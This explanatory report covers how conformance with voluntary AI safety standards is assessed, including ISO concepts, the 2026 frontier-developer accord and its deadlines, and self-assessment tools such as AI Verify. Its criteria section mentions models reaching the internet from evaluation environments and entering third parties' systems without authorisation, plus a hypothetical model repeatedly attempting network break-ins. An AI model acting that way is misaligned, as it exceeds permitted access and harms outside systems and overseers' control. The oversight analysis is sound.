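# Checking whether AI developers meet voluntary safety standards: self-assessment, minimum evidence and independent audit

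## What it means to assess conformance with a voluntary AI safety standard

Conformance assessment means checking whether something meets requirements written in advance. Laboratories do this for children's toys, inspectors for meat and buildings, and auditors for factories' quality control, but the practice is newer in AI. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) have made many safety promises that no law required, and regulators, customers and outside researchers want to know which ones they keep. A voluntary AI safety standard, in the broad sense, is any published set of such promises or requirements.

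Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), or ISO/IEC 17000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. *Conformity assessment* uses "conformity" to mean the same as "conformance", and defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Under this definition, somebody must have stated the requirements, in general or detailed terms, and somebody must demonstrate that the developer meets them. A developer with excellent practices but no records therefore has nothing to show an assessor.

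The thing being assessed, which ISO calls the object, can be a product, process, organisation, person or claim. These are easy to confuse. A certificate for a company's management process covers only that process, and a model developed under it may still fail a safety test.

### Four kinds of text a developer may have to live up to

Committees write **formal technical standards**. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, quotes the usual definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Drafters of such standards mark a requirement with "shall" and a recommendation with "should", so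 an assessor can tell which provisions an organisation must meet to conform.

**Government guidance** is looser. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, groups good practice under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage) and leaves organisations to adapt it to their circumstances, so two developers can both follow it in good faith and do quite different things.

**Signed commitments** are promises that companies make jointly, often to a government. The current example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls and an outside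 auditor to assess whether the controls work.

**A company's own safety framework** is its published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer picks the requirements and can rewrite them. A 2025 California law, SB 53, now requires larger frontier developers to have such a framework, though much of what goes into it is still voluntary. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed this requirement to large developers and gave those that make less than $500 million a lighter reporting duty.

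Of these texts, ISO/IEC 42001 has the best system for checking conformance, with professional certifiers and settled procedures, but it deals with management in general. The most specific promises about dangerous capabilities tend to be in the frameworks that developers wrote for themselves, and no comparable profession has emerged to check them.

### Who does the checking

ISO classifies assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider assesses itself. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a hospital does when it tests a diagnostic model before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. People usually use "independent audit" to mean a third-party assessment.

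Whether an assessment is first-party depends on who controls it. If a developer hires a consultancy to examine its safety procedures and directs the work, ISO still counts the assessment as first-party. ISO's examples of first parties also include investors in the object being assessed. On that reading, a cloud company that has invested in a model would be a first party when it tests the model.

Regulators fit the scheme badly. ISO lists them as second parties on the grounds that they represent the interests of consumers and the public, but NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* gives government its own category because of its role in enforcing legal requirements. NIST's arrangement seems more useful for AI, since a regulator can compel answers and impose penalties, which a customer cannot do.

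### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

People use these words interchangeably in everyday speech. The definitions below paraphrase ISO's, except for accreditation, which follows Carnahan and Phelps's wording. The AI examples are illustrations.

| Activity | What the assessor does | With an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure | Puts a fixed set of virology questions to a model and records the score |
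| Inspection | Examines the object and determines whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirement is general | Examines the protection around a model's weights and judges whether it is adequate |
| Audit | Gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively against requirements | Goes through a year of release records to see whether each model had the tests that company policy prescribes |
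| Certification | Issues a statement, as a third party, that the object meets the requirements | Grants a company an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Accreditation | Attests that an assessor is competent to do a particular kind of assessment | Examines the body that grants those certificates |

Testing and inspection produce information, but as Carnahan and Phelps point out, neither includes an attestation, the formal statement that the object meets the requirements. A developer that reports "external experts tested our model" has therefore said that testing took place, but not whether the model meets the requirements.

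ISO notes that the requirements an audit checks against must exist before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what information to collect. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, reports that the people consulted disagreed over whether independent audits of AI were possible at all before agreed criteria existed.

Separate certification bodies issue certificates for ISO standards. ISO itself does not, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is inaccurate. Accreditation is a check on the certification bodies themselves. ISO describes it as optional, and a certifier without it may still be reputable. The European Union gives accreditation more weight. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which private bodies assess products, and a single public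 accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors those private bodies.

ISO also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful. Validation confirms only that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. The claim "We ran these tests in March and the model scored 12%" can be verified, but "This model is safe to offer to the public" is a claim about the future and can at most be validated.

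### How a standard can be voluntary and still have a regulator checking it

"Voluntary" describes only the decision to adopt a standard, and conformance may still be checked independently afterwards. For example, manufacturers don't have to seek the US Environmental Protection Agency's ENERGY STAR label, but the agency relies on independent certification to protect the label's integrity, according to Carnahan and Phelps.

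A voluntary standard can gain legal weight when a law refers to it. In the EU, some standards are "harmonised", which means that the EU has cited them in its Official Journal in support of a particular law. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, an organisation that demonstrates conformity with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show some other way that it meets them. Under the EU's AI Act, Jacobs and colleagues write, a provider of biometric systems may assess itself by internal control if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor with official standing.

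California's version is lighter because it is a duty to explain and names no particular standard. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), developers must describe in their frameworks how they comply with national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice.

Buyers can also pressure developers to conform. ISO notes that certification is a contractual requirement in some industries. A government department could require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its tender for an AI system, and a developer would then need one to win the contract, even though the standard is formally voluntary.

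The remaining route applies when a company chooses to claim that it meets a standard, because a false claim may be unlawful. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) reports that SB 53 bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) also lists a large developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that carry a civil penalty. To enforce either rule, an official has to assess conformance by comparing what the developer wrote with what it did.

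### From requirement to attestation

Carnahan and Phelps describe the sequence that every scheme follows in some form. An assessor examines the object against the requirements and collects evidence. Someone decides from the evidence whether the object meets them. If it does, someone issues an attestation, and later checks keep the attestation valid. Much can go wrong between these steps, even with a simple requirement such as *test the model for dangerous capabilities before release*.

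Two honest people could disagree about whether a developer had met the requirement as it stands, because it doesn't specify which capabilities count, which version of the model the testers must use, or whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. If the developer settles on biological and cyber capabilities, the final version of the model, and any access by outside customers, an assessor can work with the requirement, but it may now leave out something important. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, which would not give buyers confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

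As evidence, the assessor would want test logs with dates and a version identifier, the scores, and the record of the decision to release. Some of this is public in California. According to Regulatory Oversight, a frontier developer there must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover the developer's risk assessment results and any involvement of third parties. Many developers already publish a model card or system card, which describes a model's tests and limits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a card with the same information meets this requirement. But a card is still the developer's own summary of its tests, so an assessor who wants to verify it needs the logs.

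If the logs show thorough tests on 3 May, but the developer then trained the model for two more weeks and released it without retesting, this is a nonconformity, however good the tests were, because the requirement named the final version. If the logs are missing, the assessor can record a failure to demonstrate conformance without alleging that nobody ran the tests, because ISO words the decision as a conclusion that fulfilment "has or has not been demonstrated". ISO also puts a review before the decision, to consider whether the evidence-gathering was adequate. An assessor who had looked at only one release out of nine might not pass this review.

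ISO calls an attestation a declaration when the developer issues the statement itself, and a certification when a third party does. A buyer's own attestation has no special name. Each statement has a scope, here one version of one model and two kinds of capability, and ISO cautions that the statement provides no legal guarantee by itself.

As a rule of thumb, Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration enough if the consequences of nonconformity are low, suitable penalties exist, or the product can be taken off the market. Frontier models fit these conditions poorly. Overlooking a model's capability to help with biological weapons could have serious consequences. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights the public has downloaded. The case for relying on a declaration therefore depends mostly on penalties. *U.S. Conformity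 Assessment System* describes the general American practice as matching the rigour and independence of the check to the risk, but warns that too heavy a scheme adds cost and delays products. By that logic, the dangerous-capability requirement needs a highly independent check.

Standards bodies use the word **surveillance** for repeating an assessment so that the attestation stays valid. Developers update their models often, so a customer can learn little about the September version of a model from a statement about the May version.

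### Whether a safeguard exists, whether staff followed it, whether it worked

An assessor can check the same testing requirement at very different depths. The shallowest check, of *existence*, is whether the developer has a written testing policy, a set of tests and a person in charge of them. An assessor can often do this in an afternoon from documents alone. A check of *operation* covers whether staff followed the policy for each release, including those under deadline pressure. For this, the assessor needs records covering a period and some freedom to choose which ones to see.

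It is harder to check *effectiveness*, that is, whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous capability if the model had one. A very capable model can score low if the team testing it gives it few tools and little time, even when every form is filled in correctly. Someone who read the policy and logs only for completeness would not notice the problem.

Established management-system certification is best at showing whether an organisation's policies exist and are carried out. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the certifier compares the documented policies with the standard and then audits their implementation on a continuing basis. This is useful evidence, because a company with no testing policy is unlikely to test well. But the certificate is not enough evidence for a buyer to conclude that the company's tests catch dangerous models.

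Part of the difficulty is how requirements are written. Carnahan and Phelps contrast two standards for a water pipe. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge, while a performance standard prescribes the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it. "Test the model before release" is closer to a design standard, because a developer can meet it in full whatever the tests find. A performance standard would limit what the released model can help an attacker do, and would need a test method that experts trust. For many of the severe risks that developers write about, there is still little agreement on such methods.

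NTIA asked for both sorts of check, writing that audits should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about a system's performance and limitations as well as its governance controls. Some people NTIA consulted feared that audits would become rote checklists or "audit-washing", in which weak criteria make a system look better than it is. An audit that checks only whether controls exist is the easiest kind to abuse in this way, because its findings are true but seem to show more than they do.

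An assessor can still check effectiveness. They can give the developer's test team a model already known to have a dangerous skill, without telling the team about the skill, and see whether the tests find it. If the tests miss it, the assessor has found a weakness that paperwork would not have shown.

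## Turning commitments into requirements that can be checked

Before collecting any evidence, an assessor has to settle what the developer must do, which company is responsible for it, which models it applies to, when it is due, and what will count as proof. A good technical standard specifies most of these details, but joint pledges by politicians and chief executives usually leave several open. The assessor then has to fill the gaps or find someone with the authority to do so.

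The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a good pledge to work through because its signatories build many of the leading models and it is very short. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, including a page of signatures.

### What the six companies promised

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The other signatures are those of Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries a news-agency account that follows the text closely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

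1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
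3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent board committee supervises the other three layers. The control teams and both the internal and the external auditors report to it, and it makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord carries no penalty. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a "statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An assessor can still check whether the companies kept their promises, as with other voluntary standards.

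Identifying which companies are bound by the accord takes some care. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was among the executives who met Trump that day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*), but Amazon is not one of the six signatories and has no obligations under the accord. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and the deadlines that followed in December apply to SpaceX. The board committee for xAI's models would then presumably sit at SpaceX, whose directors also oversee its rocket business.

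### Starting from the exact wording

Press accounts of the accord differ in ways that would change an audit. Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish the four layers, while Webindia123 writes that the document "mandates" them. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so an assessor who applied that convention would find no requirements in the four layers. That reading is probably too strict, because the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and there is no sign that they were following the drafting rules of standards bodies.

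Accounts of the auditor's job vary more. According to Webindia123, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. In the Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters story, auditors assess whether the AI systems themselves work as their designers intended. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the job had become monitoring the safety of the models by December.

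These are different audits and can produce opposite results. Suppose a model repeatedly tries to break into another company's network, and the developer's monitoring catches and blocks every attempt. An auditor of the controls would write a favourable report because they worked, but an auditor of the model would not, because no designer intended the break-ins. Webindia123's version is the closest to the signed text, so an assessor should probably start from the controls and state in the report that they did so.

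### The deadlines, and what meeting them would prove

The September text contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Semafor, the news site that broke the story, described "official deadlines for four central goals" of a nonbinding accord (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published the commitments on X the same evening, and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them as five items. The first two columns below follow Stan's list, and the third suggests evidence that an assessor could ask for.

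| Deadline | Commitment | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Names, start dates, reporting line, written mandate |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Signed contract showing its date and scope |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement, with a date for each control |
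| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, and a record of who approved them and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and check compliance | Minutes, attendance, and the papers the directors read |

Dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January, anyone who can see the contracts will be able to tell which companies have hired an auditor. But hiring an auditor is a small part of what the September text promises. A company could meet the deadline before anyone had examined its controls, by signing a contract on 31 December for work that starts in the summer. Stan and Faisal both point out that there is no date for finishing an audit. To address this, an assessor would ask for three more dates: when the auditor starts work, when the board committee receives the report, and when the company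 must have fixed the problems the auditor found.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for their controls, and an audit needs criteria to check against. A contract signed in December may have to leave its scope open or refer to standards that nobody has approved yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, which "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Third-party audits were among the requirements that had such prerequisites.

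Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports. If the auditors start work around the new year, a board committee that meets in January is unlikely to have a report to review and will depend mostly on what managers tell it.

The word "aim" also makes the commitments harder to check. In Stan's list it applies only to the board meeting, but Faisal reports that the White House described the measures in general as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. On a literal reading, a company that tried and failed to hire an auditor has kept its commitment. The assessor would then have to look for evidence of effort, such as a dated invitation to bidders, which is a much weaker check than looking for a contract.

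### Writing criteria for "robust internal controls"

"Internal control" is an established term in corporate governance. Governance Authority's *Internal Control*, an entry in an online compliance glossary, describes it as the processes, policies and procedures that help an organisation operate effectively, report accurately and obey the rules. The entry distinguishes a control's design from how well it operates, and states that controls give "reasonable, rather than absolute, assurance". The word "robust" implies more assurance than usual but does not specify how much more.

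An assessor could turn the phrase into criteria such as these, which are illustrations and come from no published scheme:

- For each named risk (cyberattack, biological threats, chemical threats, unintended access to other systems) the company has a written control and a named person in charge of it.
- Staff test each model for these risks before anyone in the company uses it for ordinary work, before release, and after any further training.
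- Automatic monitoring covers every session in which a model can run code or reach the internet, including sessions that are themselves safety tests.
- In an unannounced drill, a test team stages 20 attempts by a model to reach a forbidden system, and the monitoring catches at least 18.
- An engineer examines each serious alert within 24 hours. The company fixes the cause within 30 days, or an executive signs a record of why it has not.

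Each line is a statement that an assessor could find to be false. Reasonable people could still disagree over whether these are the right criteria, most likely over the third. The accord refers to monitoring "during training and deployment". Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents came before the accord, so they can't be breaches of it. If the same thing happened next year, one assessor could argue that an evaluation is neither training nor deployment, so the monitoring duty did not apply. Another could answer that the companies promised to keep their models from hacking, wherever the models are running. The second reading fits the accord's purpose better, given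 the incidents that led up to it, but the first is a fair reading of the words.

They might also disagree about what a single incident proves. The companies committed to "ensure" that models do not access systems in unintended ways, and on a literal reading one break-in is a nonconformity. An assessor with a background in financial controls would find that reading odd, because that profession usually accepts that a well-designed control can fail occasionally. The assessor would want to know whether the failure was isolated and how quickly staff responded.

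Twenty attempts are too few for the drill, although having a number makes it look more objective. If the monitoring catches 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will still pass by catching at least 18 of 20 in about one drill in five. With 200 attempts and a pass mark of 180, the same monitoring would pass less than once in a thousand drills. Two assessors applying the same 90% pass mark could easily reach different verdicts on the same company if one accepts the small drill and the other insists on the large one.

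### Writing criteria for "independent external auditor"

The table below gives two readings of each part of the phrase. Neither assessor is being unreasonable.

| Words | One assessor accepts | Another also requires or prefers |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent" | A firm with no shares in the developer and no part in designing its controls | Less than a tenth of the firm's income from that developer |
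| "External" | A separate company that the developer pays | Freedom to choose which records to see and to write its own conclusions |
| "Auditor or evaluator" | A laboratory that tests models for dangerous skills | A firm that examines the controls |
| "Hire" (in the December list) | A signed contract | A contract with dates for the start of work and the report |

The text helps with some of these. Under the accord, the outside body must assess whether controls operate as intended, so a laboratory that only measured how much a model knows about viruses would not meet the requirement, even though it is an "evaluator". The ISO definitions support the stricter reading of "external", since they treat an assessment that the developer directs as the developer's own. The text contains no guidance on fees, and a limit of a tenth is only a guess at where dependence begins.

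An assessor who has to make such choices should publish them before seeing any evidence. Otherwise the assessor may be tempted to interpret a commitment leniently for a company that made an effort and strictly for one that was rude.

### Model, deployed system or whole company

The same requirement can apply to a model, to a system built around it, or to the company. A model is one version of the trained weights. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and permissions. Suppose a developer puts the same weights into a chat window and into an agent that can run code on the open internet. The two systems would differ greatly in how likely they are to break into a network, but a test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

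The accord mixes commitments about models, systems and the company. Its first layer is mostly about models, but the promise about unintended access applies to systems, because access depends on permissions. The commitment to a board committee applies to the company. An assessor can choose the unit to assess for each requirement and collect the matching evidence: test results for a named version of the model, permission lists and monitoring records for a system, or minutes and reporting lines for the company.

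Assessors have a reason to assess the company rather than each of its systems, because it costs less. They can examine a company's process once a year, whereas a developer may update its models every few weeks and each update could need new tests. But an annual review of the process may miss a release that staff rushed. A reasonable compromise is to examine the process yearly and check it against releases that the assessor chooses, including at least one rushed release. The assessor should also state which systems the sample left out, because a result for one system may not hold for another.

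Someone also has to decide which models are "frontier" models. Webindia123's account of the accord includes no definition. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the "covered frontier models" in a separate federal framework as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "today's" makes this hard to assess, because a model that was among the best in January may be ordinary by autumn. It isn't clear whether the duties then lapse, though the model is no less dangerous than before. California's SB 53 instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone with the training records can apply that test, but it would miss a very capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

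### When the developer writes the yardstick

Two of the accord's four layers depend on controls "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. In practice an auditor will look for that intention in the company's safety framework and internal policies. The December deadlines reinforce this, because the minimum standards due in January are "internal" ones. Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums, some of them very low, and all could later receive favourable audit reports.

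When a developer writes its own safety framework, the commitments can be too vague to breach. For example, a developer that promised to "apply safeguards proportionate to the risk" could say afterwards that whatever safeguards it applied seemed proportionate at the time. An assessor could more easily check a promise not to release a model that scores above 50% on a named biology test until two outside teams have each spent 40 hours trying to get past its filters and failed. A provision is not yet a requirement if neither the developer nor the assessor can say what evidence would show a breach.

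The developer can also change the framework, often for good reason, as models become too capable for existing tests and researchers discover new risks. But suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that scores above 50%. A new model scores 55% in May, the company raises the limit to 60% in June, and it releases the model in July. The release complies with the framework in force at the time. Anyone who relied on the earlier version would feel cheated, and an auditor who had only the current document would not know that the limit had changed.

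Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. An assessor can easily check the public acknowledgement. It is much harder to check whether the landscape had changed, because the company makes that judgement itself while under pressure from a competitor.

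Assessors can handle revisions fairly well if they plan for them. They can record which version was in force at each important decision, compare it with the previous one, and report every change that lowered a requirement, with its date, the person who approved it and the reason given. The change in June would then appear in the audit report next to the score from May. California already requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks with a justification.

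All of this assumes that the assessor can read the standard. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release and decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company conforms to the framework.

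### Flexible wording and fixed criteria

There are good reasons to leave commitments loose. AI changes quickly, and precise rules may be out of date before anyone has audited against them. According to Duball, Johnson told reporters that the ideas in an earlier House task force report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress. A developer bound to a particular test would have to keep running it even after every model could pass, using staff who might otherwise be building a better test. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including work on making models safer. A fixed threshold may also encourage developers to do just enough to meet it.

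But loose wording makes a commitment hard to check. Some critics told the same reporters that the accord's language was too vague and broad, and the reporters noted that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form. With wording this broad, a company can describe what it did last year as compliance and change nothing. Customers can't compare two developers that each define "robust" for themselves, and an auditor who wants to record a failure has little in the text to cite if the developer objects.

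The case for flexibility is strongest for test methods, because they go out of date. It is weak for most of the other gaps in the accord. Rapid progress in AI doesn't justify leaving open which legal entity made the promise, when the auditor must report, or whether monitoring covers safety tests. Drafters could fix these points now, put the test methods in an annex that they revise every six months, and require each new method to be at least as demanding as the one it replaces.

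Financial auditors have the advantage of criteria that their clients did not write. Companies and auditors commonly judge controls over financial reporting against recognised criteria such as the COSO framework, as Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* explains. COSO is general enough to suit very different businesses, but a company cannot rewrite it to excuse a decision it wants to take. AI developers may get a similar shared standard. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry create a self-regulatory body that sets standards for safety and security. No developer could then lower its requirements alone, though the developers could still agree to lower them together.

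## Self-assessment tools and what their results show

The cheapest way to apply written criteria is to have the developer's own staff do it. Several governments have published tools for this. Most list good practices with a question about each, and some also require documents. The tools differ most in what happens to the answers.

| Tool | What the company produces | Position in December 2026 | Outside review of the answers |
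|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Completed checklist, test results, summary report | In use, and since May 2025 also for generative AI | None, unless the company arranges it |
| AI Management Essentials (UK) | Multiple-choice answers | Dropped in February 2026, before its final version | None in the design |
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard (Australia) | Nothing to submit | Still online, but the government now promotes newer guidance | None |
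| Hiroshima reporting framework (G7, run by the OECD) | A public written report | Version 2.0 since May 2026 | For completeness, not for substance |
| Internal control under the EU's AI Act | A signed declaration of conformity | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None before sale, though authorities may check later |

### How AI Verify works, from question to report

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022 for traditional AI, such as models that score loan applications. The checklist in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has four levels. It starts with eleven principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. Each principle has outcomes the company wants to achieve, each outcome has processes for achieving it, and each process has a description of the evidence that would show the company followed it. A process and its evidence make up one check.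 The Foundation currently lists 106 checks, spread very unevenly across the principles, with 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and one for explainability. It has also mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, so a company preparing for certification can reuse some of its answers.

The company answers each check with "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable". According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, instructions for the version that covers classification models, "Yes" means that the company has implemented the criterion and has documents to show it. "No" means that it has not implemented the criterion, and "Not Applicable" means that the criterion is irrelevant to the use case. In a box next to the answer, a company that answers No or Not Applicable should give its reasons. A company that answers Yes should describe what it did or how it documented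 the evidence, but only "where applicable". It seems that the stricter requirement should apply to Yes answers, because an outsider most needs to check those.

Most of the evidence is the company's own paperwork. For a check on security training, for example, the company can provide attendance records or certificates. For a check on version control, it needs records of the code, settings and source data behind each version of the model. Some checks require test results instead, and the AI Verify Foundation offers two toolkits to produce them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original toolkit tests traditional AI for fairness, explainability and robustness. For a loan model, these tests would show whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of applicants than others, which facts about an applicant affect the score most, and whether the score remains reliable when the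 data are slightly wrong.

The second set, Project Moonshot, is for applications built on large language models. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and supports red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In one of the Foundation's sample questions, the application must judge whether a garbled description of nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is true. Moonshot's core benchmarks cover inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. These suit a bank's chatbot. One of the safety checks also covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a frontier developer would need other tests to find out whether its model can break into a network by itself.

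Neither set of tests has a pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the tool does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". In the current framework, the company's own staff, such as the product manager and the risk team, decide whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use. Favourable results therefore show that the company ran the tests and was satisfied with the scores.

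AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes a workflow that ends with a report. The company first picks a report template, which determines the tests and checks it has to complete. The foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, from 2023, is 71 pages long and covers a model that predicts credit risk. Only an unmodified report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report. This rule protects readers against a company that edits its results afterwards, but not against one that entered overly generous answers.

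No one routinely checks the answers. The Foundation lists external auditors among the framework's possible users, and a company may hire one. The Foundation also accredits AI testing firms for twelve months at a time, after reviewing their technical competence, finances and track record. This accreditation covers only technical testing and explicitly excludes process and audit governance, so a buyer can't assume that an accredited firm that tested a product also read the checklist.

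### One check, filled in

Check 4.3.1, on assessing risks in each use case, shows how much can depend on one answer. Larkfield, an invented developer, is about to sell Lark 3, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The check requires three pieces of evidence: documentation of the model's intended uses, capabilities and limitations; a "plan to halt development or deployment if it poses unacceptable risk"; and documentation of how Larkfield adapted, improved or fine-tuned the model.

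| Evidence | What Larkfield has on file | What a careful reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses, capabilities, limitations | A model card of 4 March | Customers will get a version that Larkfield finished on 20 March |
| Plan to halt | A sentence in the safety policy: managers may pause a release if the risks are unacceptable | It includes no threshold, no named decision-maker and no procedure |
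| Adaptation and fine-tuning | A complete log of training runs | Nothing is missing |

Larkfield's compliance manager ticks Yes and writes in the box, "Risk assessment complete. See model card and safety policy." This isn't a lie, since Larkfield did assess the risks and has documents for all three parts. A stricter person would tick No, because a sentence allowing managers to pause a release isn't a plan for pausing one. The form can't record that one part is excellent, one is slightly out of date and one hardly exists.

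The description of the process adds five more items to the bundle: consulting the relevant people, red teaming, independent evaluation, stating what the safeguards must prevent, and storing the documentation with the model so that reviewers see it before release. Although it would look worse to a customer, a much more useful entry for Larkfield's managers would be: "No. Model card and training log complete. No threshold or decision-maker for halting a release; head of safety to propose both by 30 April."

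### The British, Australian and G7 tools

The UK's AI Management Essentials was meant to be simpler. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented it mainly as help for small companies that found the existing standards hard to navigate. DSIT planned for companies to answer a questionnaire, then receive a rating for each section and a list of suggested improvements. The tool would assess their processes but not their products, and companies would not receive a certificate.

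The questionnaire, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, has ten sections of multiple-choice questions and no space for evidence. Many answers let the company skip the questions that follow. This saves time, but one skip is a mistake. Question 5.4 is about whether the company has processes for responding to system failures, and question 5.5 is about whether it has defined the conditions under which it would have to stop developing or using a system. A company that answers "Not for any" to 5.4 goes straight to 5.6, so the companies least prepared for a failure would never see 5.5.

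DSIT consulted on the draft and received 65 responses, most of them favourable. Some respondents found certain questions too subjective to answer accurately. Others pointed out that a company using somebody else's model often can't see how the supplier trained it. DSIT had also raised the possibility of making the tool a condition for selling AI to the government. Respondents expected this to be a strong incentive, but noted that the government would then need a way to audit the answers. In February 2026, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, announced that the department "will not be publishing AIME" and would instead write guidance for small companies that use AI.

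The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) has ten guardrails for organisations throughout the AI supply chain. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (October 2025) condensed them into six practices and paid more attention to developers. The standard remains online, and the government says the new guidance "evolves" it. *Australia launches new AI guidance*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, treats the guidance as a replacement. A company that still claims to meet "the Australian standard" should say which of the two texts it means.

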